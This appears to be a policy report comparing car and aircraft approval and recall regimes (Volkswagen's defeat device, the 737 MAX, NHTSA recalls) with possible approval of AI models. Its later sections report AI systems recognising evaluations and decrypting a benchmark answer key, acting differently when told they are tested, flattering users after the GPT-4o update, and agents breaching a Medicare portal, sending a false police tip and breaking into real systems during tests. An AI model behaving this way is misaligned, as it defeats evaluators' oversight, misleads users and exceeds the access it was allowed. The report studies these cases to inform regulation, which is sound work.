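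An approval requirement prevents only harm that would not have happened anyway. In the worked example, with the most accurate test, the requirement stops being worthwhile if criminals could cause more than about 56% of the same damage with models it does not cover. Anderljung and colleagues reason similarly about individual abilities, which they would treat as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk. If foreign rivals are some months behind, though, holding back the first model with a new ability can still give defenders time to prepare, which for cyberattacks would mean finding and fixing the flaws the model could exploit.

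Countries with lighter rules may also attract developers. Carpenter and Ezell take this risk seriously, but they describe a case in which the opposite happened. European countries long had less demanding drug trials and easier approval standards than the United States. Europe then tightened its rules, rather than the United States relaxing its own to compete, and many observers now consider Europe's rules stricter.

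## Two approval failures: Volkswagen diesels and the Boeing 737 MAX

Volkswagen's diesel cars and Boeing's 737 MAX airliner both had government approval. The cars' emission controls worked fully only in the laboratory. The 737 MAX had a flight-control function that its regulator did not properly understand, and 346 people died in two crashes.

Prosecutors and legislators obtained internal documents from both companies, so outsiders know unusually well how these two approvals went wrong. But the cases are famous because they were failures, so they are little help in estimating how often approval fails. They also can't show what would have happened without approval, because competing cars and airliners needed it too.

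### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

In an emissions test, a car stands in a laboratory with its driven wheels on rollers, and a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. The main American test lasts 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km. Because the pattern is fixed, different laboratories can compare results, but manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like.

In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers were developing a diesel for the American market. According to a statement of facts that the company agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, their supervisors realised that the car could not both meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers, so the engineers wrote software to detect the emissions test. Some of them objected that autumn, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

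In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the code from engine software and technical documents, many of which car-tuning enthusiasts had traded online. The engine computer treated every journey as a possible test until its checks ruled that out. When the engine started, the program checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, but the accepted ranges were so wide that almost any start passed. It then compared the distance the car had covered over time with up to seven pairs of curves that Volkswagen had stored. Each pair marked the highest and lowest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a test. Once the car had gone outside the limits of every pair, the program switched to road settings.

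The road settings could change how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust gas it recirculated. Recirculation reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. In larger engines, similar software used less of the fluid that neutralises nitrogen oxides, so the cars could have a smaller tank for it and more room for luggage.

The software sometimes misclassified ordinary driving as a test. In 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. They changed the software so that cars started with road settings instead of test settings, and added a check for steering wheel movement, since the wheel isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version during maintenance of cars already on the road, and told regulators and customers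 that the update was an improvement.

Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device, the legal term for a feature that weakens emission controls in normal use, in 406. Their search looked for Volkswagen's code, and many of the files came from a Volkswagen site for repair shops, so the results can't be used to estimate the rate across the industry. In the Fiat 500X, they found a simpler timer that made the car clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The European laboratory test lasted less than 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, but the timer could reduce cleaning after the test period without detecting the test.

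### The West Virginia road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars in ordinary driving. The award was about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), members of the university's team. The team rented two of the cars, got the third from a private owner, and checked all three for faults.

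For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted each car with a portable exhaust analyser. The five routes were a motorway near Los Angeles, a mountain road, and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. Not every car drove all five. California's regulator also tested two of the cars on its rollers. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

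| Car | Laboratory result | Road result |
|---|---|---|
| A (2.0 litres, nitrogen oxide trap) | about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (2.0 litres, fluid injection) | about 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (3.0 litres, fluid injection) | not tested | near the limit, but about 10 times on the mountain road |

Faulty equipment could not explain the gap, because the portable analyser's nitrogen oxide results differed from the laboratory's by less than a fifth when the team ran both on car B. On a drive of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, car B's emissions averaged six times the limit but fell below it when the car cruised steadily on flat roads. The third car showed that a diesel could stay close to the limit in city traffic.

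Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they kept the makers anonymous. They suggested innocent explanations for car B's results, such as an undersized catalyst, and warned against generalizing beyond these three cars. The university later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

### Why regulators missed it, and how they got a confession

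Volkswagen admitted that 11 million cars worldwide had the software. About 585,000 of them were in the United States. Some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The EPA told its Office of Inspector General that it missed the fraud because diesels were a tiny share of American cars, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, and the agency relied on standard tests. The office's report, *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), also lists earlier cases, including one in 1974 in which Volkswagen had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. Fox Business' *Audit* reported that outside experts told the office there had been no clear red flags.

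The United States also required manufacturers to test customers' cars after sale, at around 10,000 and 50,000 miles. These tests ran on rollers with the same driving patterns as the approval test, so the software could defeat them too. The government required road testing for heavy trucks but not for cars. Checking products after sale adds little protection against this kind of cheating if the later test resembles the first.

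European authorities had less excuse. European law had banned defeat devices since 2007. In 2011 the European Commission's own research centre reported that diesels emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory (European Court of Auditors, *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal*, 2019). Yet none of the four national authorities that testified to the European Parliament had checked cars outside the approval test, according to *See hear speak no evil*, a summary of the hearings by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

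The road tests exposed the gap in 2014, but regulators waited more than a year for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs that it knew would not fix the cause. California's regulator ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Because Volkswagen needed new certificates each year, the regulators could threaten to withhold approval for the 2016 cars. In August 2015, with that approval at stake, a Volkswagen employee ignored the company's script and told California that the cars behaved differently on rollers. The company admitted to the defeat device two weeks later.

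Approval therefore failed to prevent the fraud but gave regulators the leverage to end it. That leverage worked only when regulators had their own evidence. In January 2015, California refused to approve the larger 3.0-litre diesels until Audi, Volkswagen's subsidiary, confirmed that the cars did not have the same problem. Audi gave a false assurance on 24 March, and California approved them the next day.

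### On-road tests, disclosure and Euro 7

The European Union responded by adding a road test with a portable analyser to its approval procedure. The law sets a conformity factor, the multiple of the laboratory limit that a car may emit on the road. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The Union at first allowed 168 mg on the road, a factor of 2.1, although the initial proposal was 128 mg, a factor of 1.6. It later cut the factor to 1.43 and then to 1.1.

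Some margin for measurement error is reasonable, since portable analysers are less accurate than laboratory ones. But a factor of 2.1 seems meant much more to give manufacturers time to redesign their cars than to allow for error.

A car cannot recognise a road test as easily as a fixed laboratory pattern, because traffic and weather vary. But the road test still has limits on conditions such as temperature and altitude. The European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might design cars to be clean only within those limits, and suggested testing cars in use outside them. The market checks required since the 2018 overhaul could include such tests. Independent groups may also test cars, although the auditors expected the cost to discourage many.

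Regulators also want to know what the software is meant to do. The United States already required manufacturers to list every feature that changes how the emission controls work, justify each one, and state which parameters it senses (ICCT, 2016). Volkswagen left its software off the list. The European Union introduced a similar duty in 2016. A manufacturer that intends to cheat can lie on such a list, but the duty makes an undisclosed feature an offence in itself and helps inspectors decide what to test.

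Inspectors must also look for forms of cheating they haven't seen before. After the scandal, British officials concentrated on finding a device identical to Volkswagen's. ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* objected that software could use many other clues, such as satellite positioning or the movement of the rear wheels. The EPA now varies the standard tests, invents new ones and measures cars on the road, and has caught other manufacturers this way. The same approach would suit AI evaluations, since AI models can also recognise tests, sometimes without anyone having designed them to.

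The European road test significantly reduced nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesels, according to the European Court of Auditors. Manufacturers also recalled more than 10 million older vehicles for repair, but the limited data available suggested that this had only a small effect on emissions.

The auditors also reported ICCT estimates for carbon dioxide, which had no comparable scandal. Between 2001 and 2016, average emissions of new cars fell by almost 31% in official tests but by only 9% on the road. Manufacturers can widen such a gap legally by exploiting flexibility in the test procedure, so official results can be a poor guide to road emissions even when a regulator finds no cheating software.

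Euro 7, the next set of European emissions rules, has applied to new types of cars and vans since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars and vans a year later, according to the European Parliament's *Type-approval of motor vehicles and engines with respect to their emissions*. CarAdvice's *European Union formally passes strict Euro 7 emissions rules into law* reported that Euro 7 keeps the existing exhaust limits for cars and vans but is stricter about solid particles. ICCT (2024) explains that it also sets minimum requirements for battery life and extends approval to brake particles and tyre wear. It is far too early to measure the effect of Euro 7.

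### An airliner approved as a change to a 1967 design

Volkswagen hid a feature from its regulator. Boeing's case is harder to classify because some officials knew about the crucial change and others did not.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first 737 in 1967. When Boeing developed the MAX, it asked the FAA to amend the 737's existing type certificate instead of applying for a new one, and the agency did so in March 2017. Under American rules, a changed aircraft must generally meet current requirements, except in areas the change does not affect or where compliance would be impractical. The FAA used an exception to let the MAX keep an older system for alerting pilots to faults.

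Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Any new feature that pilots had to learn about was therefore a commercial problem.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated when sensors indicated both a steep angle and a high load on the aircraft, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

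In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The system could now move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, and at low speeds it no longer needed the high load to activate. One faulty angle sensor could therefore trigger MCAS in ordinary flight, and the system could activate again after the pilot had corrected it.

After changing MCAS, Boeing did not update the safety assessment it had given the FAA. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training said they did not. The training staff were still unaware of it when they agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those staff. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later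 acquitted him.

In the assessment, Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulations had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would trigger.

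A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. The FAA then estimated that the fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It told airlines to remind pilots of an existing emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and the grounding in the United States lasted 20 months.

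### Company staff acting for the regulator

American law lets the FAA delegate much of its checking to employees of the manufacturer, who examine designs on the agency's behalf while the company pays their salaries. At Boeing, an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees. During the MAX programme, the agency handed most of the certification plans to Boeing. Delegation has an advantage, because the company's engineers understand the aircraft best. But European vehicle law limits manufacturers' in-house technical services to certain tests, whereas Boeing's staff judged a new function whose risks depended on assumptions about pilots.

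In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2015, an engineer had emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design in response.

An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. Boeing had spread the information across documents sent to different groups, and no document treated MCAS as a complete function. The panel also criticised examining changes one by one, and recommended assessing how they affect the aircraft as a whole. In its final report in September 2020, the US House transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee considered it damning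 that an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months.

The panel's criticism applies to any scheme that approves a new AI model as an amendment to an older one. If the developer describes each new tool or ability separately, reviewers might approve each one without noticing what the model can do by combining them.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it and set penalties for managers who interfere with their work. Manufacturers must now disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input. The FAA may not delegate approval of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

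The law also barred the FAA, starting two years later, from approving airliners without a modern alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law found that Boeing had reorganised its delegated staff in a way that made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. This is modest progress, and it suggests that rules can only partly protect people who regulate their own employer.

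### The missing bolts

In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. The pilots landed safely and nobody died.

The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the door plug in place were missing. The plug's design was not at fault. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair damaged rivets nearby, but nobody recorded the opening, so no inspector knew to check the reinstalled plug. The aircraft flew in service for about two months before the plug came loose.

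Approving the design could not have prevented this, because the aircraft did not match the approved design. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers, and criticised the FAA for failing to deal effectively with Boeing's repeated record-keeping problems. The FAA responded by limiting how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. It did not need to find a fault in the approved design to impose this limit.

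An AI developer could make this kind of mistake in the system around a model's weights. If engineers switched off an approved filter to fix another fault and forgot to restore it, the service would no longer match the certificate, even though the weights still did.

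## What recall records show about cars and AI models

Tests before sale miss some faults, whether an authority or the manufacturer runs them. The manufacturer then has to repair cars that people are already driving. American officials publish detailed recall figures that go back two decades. Nobody has comparable records for AI models, so the evidence about them comes from individual cases.

### Recall law in the United States and Europe

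Under American law, a vehicle can be recalled because it breaks a federal safety standard or because it has a safety defect, meaning a dangerous fault in its design, manufacture or performance. A car that meets every standard can still have a defect. NHTSA (2026) counted 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles. Defects accounted for 649 of these recalls and about three quarters of the vehicles. Tests against the written standards would probably have missed most of those faults. European authorities can refuse to approve a dangerous design, but this power helps only if they find the danger before approving it.

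NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* requires a manufacturer to notify the agency within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. The deadline does little to limit how long the manufacturer takes to make that determination.

NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) describes the later steps. The manufacturer's report must identify the cars, summarise the problem and set out a plan for a free remedy. The manufacturer must write to owners by first-class post within 60 days. If the repair isn't ready by then, it sends an interim letter and a second letter later. It then reports the number of repaired cars every quarter for two years, then once a year for three more.

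NHTSA can order a recall (Congressional Research Service, 2020), but it more often secures one by investigating and pressuring the manufacturer. The agency influenced only 102 of the 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, but those 102 covered just over half of the recalled vehicles. Manufacturers seem willing to report many smaller faults without prompting. Large, expensive recalls depend more on NHTSA's involvement, though the agency may also choose to investigate the faults that affect the most cars.

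The European Union regulation also distinguishes dangerous vehicles from those that don't comply with the rules. It requires the manufacturer to act and to inform the approval authority immediately, rather than within a set number of days. Importers and dealers must pass on complaints about risks.

If an EU country's market surveillance authority has good reason to suspect that a vehicle is dangerous or breaks a rule, it must evaluate the vehicle. It then demands correction without delay if the risk is serious, or within a reasonable period if the vehicle breaks a rule but poses no serious risk. If the manufacturer does too little, or the danger is urgent, the authority can order a recall in its own country. The other member countries and the European Commission have a month to object. If none of them does, every member country must take similar measures; otherwise, the Commission decides.

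The repair is free, and owners who have already paid for one can be reimbursed up to the cost of the official repair. The country that acts must also state whether the vehicle failed to meet the rules or the rules were inadequate. If the rules were inadequate, the Commission must propose changing them. An AI authority would need a similar duty, because its first required evaluations would almost certainly have gaps.

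### How many cars get repaired

American recalls covered between 29 and 35 million vehicles in each year from 2021 to 2025. By the fifth quarterly report on each recall, major manufacturers had repaired about 61% of the cars and other light vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022. For recalls begun in 2024, NHTSA reports an average repair rate of 73%, but that figure also includes heavy vehicles and buses.

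Older cars are much less likely to get repaired.

| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Repaired, 2018 recalls | Repaired, 2022 recalls | Repaired, all 2018–2022 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 88.9% | 81.0% | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 65.7% | 66.2% | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 40.4% | 31.4% | 34.2% |

Manufacturers don't report repairs separately for each model year, so NHTSA has to sort recalls by the oldest vehicle each one covers. The bottom row therefore includes some fairly new cars, and the true rate for ten-year-old cars may be even lower.

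A new car usually returns to a dealer for servicing under warranty, and the dealer knows the owner. An older car may have had several owners and go to an independent garage. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports that at one manufacturer, about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars may not have been getting recall letters. In a door-to-door trial, staff found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong. Dealers cannot sell a new car with an outstanding recall, but they can generally sell a used car with one. NHTSA has no power to make an owner bring a car in for repair.

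Recalls with slow remedies also tend to have lower completion rates. When manufacturers had a remedy within 60 days, they eventually repaired about 67% of the vehicles, compared with about 45% when owners had to wait more than a year. Some of this gap may come from other differences between the recalls. The huge Takata airbag recall, for example, involved both scarce parts and old cars. Long waits are more common in large recalls. Between 2021 and 2025, manufacturers had a final remedy within two months for 79% of recalls, but those covered only 53% of the vehicles recalled. For about a fifth of recalled vehicles, the remedy took more than six months.

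### Tesla's Autopilot recall and other software fixes

Manufacturers can send some repairs over a mobile network, without finding the owner's address or booking a workshop. In 2025, they used remote updates for recalls covering 4.4 million vehicles, or 15% of all recalled vehicles, although some of these also needed other repairs. The share was 23% in 2024. A single company can greatly affect this figure. Tesla accounted for three quarters of the vehicles in remote-update recalls in 2024, and Ford for more than half in 2025.

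Tesla's recall of December 2023 is the best-documented case. It covered about two million American cars with Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA had investigated crashes involving the system and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part. Tesla conceded in its recall report that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It changed the software to try to keep drivers attentive and make it clearer when the system was on.

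The update reached most cars quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1.82 million remedied cars in Tesla's first report, in May 2024, and 2.01 million, or 98.8% of the total, in January 2026. The recall included cars from as early as 2012.

But by April 2024 the agency already doubted that the remedy worked, and it opened a new investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes involving updated cars. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and the driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns but hadn't included them in the recall, and the agency wanted to know why. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), investigators tested the cars with the camera covered and found no difference in the timing of the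 first driver warnings before and after the update.

Twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove that the update failed, because some crashes would still happen if it had partly worked. The test result is stronger evidence that it failed.

The completion rate is the share of recalled cars that have received a remedy, even if the remedy does little. If every recalled car is equally dangerous, a workshop repair that works perfectly but reaches 61% of the cars removes 61% of the total danger. An update that reaches 98.8% of them has to remove about 62% of the danger in each car it reaches to achieve the same reduction.

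Waymo's driverless taxis raise the same doubt. The company recalled its fleet in December 2025 because cars could pass school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. It said it had already updated every affected car in November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles and said most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That comparison isn't adjusted for how far the cars drove before and after the update. Even so, cars were still passing stopped school buses after the update, although Waymo has full control of its fleet and had updated every car.

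Other software fixes seem to have worked. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 because they could lose power steering, and sent out a remote update. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026). But Volvo had to replace its remedy for a reversing camera and start the repairs again after completing more than 92% of some 413,000 vehicles, according to AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, an unofficial tracker.

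### Does approval before sale give safer cars?

The United States relies on self-certification for car safety and Europe on approval, but comparing their recalls or road deaths reveals little about the two systems.

A high number of recalls can be a sign of dangerous cars or of good enforcement. A country with active investigators and strict reporting rules will record more recalls than one that rarely investigates. Its cars may be no worse, and could be safer because manufacturers expect to get caught.

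Road deaths have too many other causes to show which system of checking cars works better. Americans drive longer distances than Europeans and buy more pickup trucks and large SUVs, which can protect their own occupants while endangering people in smaller cars. Speed limits, road design, drink-driving, seat-belt use, emergency care and the age of the cars also differ. Researchers can adjust for some of these factors, for example by comparing crashes of similar severity, but American and European standards would still differ in what they require. If European cars proved safer in side impacts, the reason could be a stricter side-impact test rather than who checks the car or when.

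Many manufacturers also sell the same basic design in Europe and the United States. That design has to satisfy European authorities as well as American standards, so American buyers may get some of the benefit of European approval.

A better comparison would need similar cars on similar roads under the same standard, with approval for some and self-certification for others. One country's history is weaker evidence. The American road fatality rate fell by 80% over about six decades, which the Congressional Research Service attributes partly to new vehicle designs, automation and federal standards. This shows that large improvements were possible under self-certification, but nobody knows what the rate would have been with approval.

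American officials pressed for changes to Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance after fatal crashes, whereas European authorities got Tesla to cut the speed margin of its newer supervised system before most countries had accepted it. This is weak evidence that approval brings scrutiny earlier, because it compares two different products from one company.

Recall records are weak evidence both for and against the claim that approval makes cars safer. A government considering approval for AI therefore can't justify it with the record of cars alone. It has to argue that some AI harms would be too large or too hard to reverse for regulators to wait for a recall.

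### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI developers can also withdraw a product, and OpenAI has described one case in detail, involving GPT-4o. The model was then the default in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such an update. After fine-tuning the model, staff score its answers with several reward signals and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Teams test many small changes separately, then combine them into one new model.

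The April update changed how the model handled user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering people. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably pushed the model further toward agreement.

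The new model did well in most of the checks before release:

- Automated evaluations of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like it.
- The safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.
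- Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI trusted the evaluations and the users over the testers, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a particularly poor check because many people enjoy flattery, so a trial that measured approval was likely to count it as an improvement. The training had used a similar measure, so the trial repeated the mistake it should have caught. Volkswagen's diesels had passed the American tests of customers' cars for much the same reason.

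OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, and even supporting delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on Tuesday that all free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

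The fault therefore lasted about five days, and users didn't have to do anything to remove it. No car recall comes close to that. But very many people had used the faulty version by then, and a rollback couldn't undo the effects of advice that somebody had already followed.

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. Under rules like those for car software, the company would first have had to judge whether the change affected anything an authority had approved, and it might well have decided in good faith that it didn't. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

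Many users protested when OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, because they had grown attached to it. A car owner can ignore a recall letter and keep the car, but users of a hosted model can't keep using it once the company withdraws it. Anthropic's customers were in this position when the company had to withdraw models in June 2026. An authority that orders the withdrawal of a popular model should expect angry users, including some whose work depends on it.

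### Slow reports of AI incidents

OpenAI noticed the flattery quickly because millions of people could see it. News of two incidents from 2026 took months to reach the people affected.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

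In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have done little harm. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, Fortune, October 2026).

Both delays were far longer than the five working days American carmakers have to report a defect. But that deadline starts only once the company has identified the defect, and an AI developer may take weeks to notice that an agent has done something wrong. A similar rule for AI would only speed up reporting once an incident had been found. It could even discourage developers from looking hard for incidents, since they would have to report any they found.

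Outsiders can find dangerous cars without the manufacturer's help. Complaints about heavy steering, for example, led NHTSA to investigate Tesla. But a police officer reading a false tip has no obvious way to tell that an AI model wrote it, and the best evidence may be in the developer's logs. For AI incidents, requiring developers to search their logs could matter as much as setting a deadline for reporting.

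Two cases can't show how long reports usually take. Journalists wrote about these two partly because the delays were embarrassing, and quicker reports may have attracted less attention. Undetected incidents don't appear in any count.

### Downloaded weights

OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update because it controlled the computers that ran the model. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that with an open model, "you can't roll these things back".

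The developer of an open-weight model can remove the file from its own website, ask other sites to do the same and publish a corrected version, but none of this changes copies that people have already saved. Those copies can run offline, and anyone who has one can share it or use it to build other models. The developer usually has no list of who has copies.

Car recalls suggest that just asking people to stop using a released model would achieve little. Carmakers have registration records, a legal duty to write to owners, and dealers who do the repair for free, yet about a third of recalled vehicles still go unrepaired. Unlike an unrepaired car, which is eventually scrapped, a weights file doesn't wear out, though people may stop using it when better models appear.

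How well a recall works also depends on the kind of fault. If an open-weight model flattered its users or gave bad medical advice by mistake, most businesses running it would want the corrected version, and a public warning would reach many of them. If the model could help someone make a weapon, the people most likely to misuse it would have a strong reason to keep the old copy. By warning the public, the developer would also be telling those people which version to keep.

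## Whether tests of an AI model can replace a physical specification

Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so an authority would have to rely on what it learned about an open-weight model before release. Most of that would come from evaluations, whose results would have to serve the same purpose as the dimensions in a car's approval file. Like a frontal crash test, an evaluation would have to measure a defined property, produce the same result in another laboratory, and help predict what happens in use.

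### What an evaluation score measures

An evaluation score can reflect something other than the property it is supposed to measure.

BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answer key, so its answers were not evidence of skill at searching. Scores can also rise because developers have trained their models on the test questions. An expert quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said this could be the explanation if every model scored 95%.

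Carmakers also know the crash test in advance and design for it. But to pass, they have to build a structure that absorbs the energy of a real impact, so designing for the test usually makes the car safer. By contrast, an AI model that has learned the answers to a set of test questions may have learned nothing else.

New test questions can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments for flaws that can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

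The practice networks that testers use to measure hacking skills also leave out much of what an attacker would face. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, acknowledged in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that its networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A high score therefore did not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

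### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of its uses. If *n* trials are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, an authority can be 95% confident that the model fails in no more than about 0.03% of uses. This limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If people use the model a billion times a day, the limit allows up to 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the authority would need three billion trials without a failure to lower the limit to one a day. How much this matters depends on the kind of failure, because a service could continue despite 300,000 rude answers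 a day but not if it gave out 300,000 working recipes for a pathogen.

Real safety tests are often much smaller. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI staff tested whether models would attack outsiders during simulated hacking exercises. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did in 500. The formula gives upper limits of 1% and 0.6%.

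Even these limits are too optimistic, because the runs weren't independent. The researchers used 100 scenarios and repeated each one three or five times. If every repetition of a scenario ended the same way, each model effectively had only 100 independent trials, and the limit for both models would be about 3%.

The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. Testers choose the scenarios, and users bring problems the testers didn't think of. Some users look for failures on purpose, and one who finds a prompt that causes a failure can share it with thousands of others. Copies of a model are identical, so the prompt will probably work on all of them.

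Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have missed all three about 80% of the time.

It later found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. A much larger sample of other tests might have revealed no incidents.

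### How much scores depend on the conditions

One added sentence in the instructions can change a model's test result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the experiment and calls it tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's could easily decide whether a model passes.

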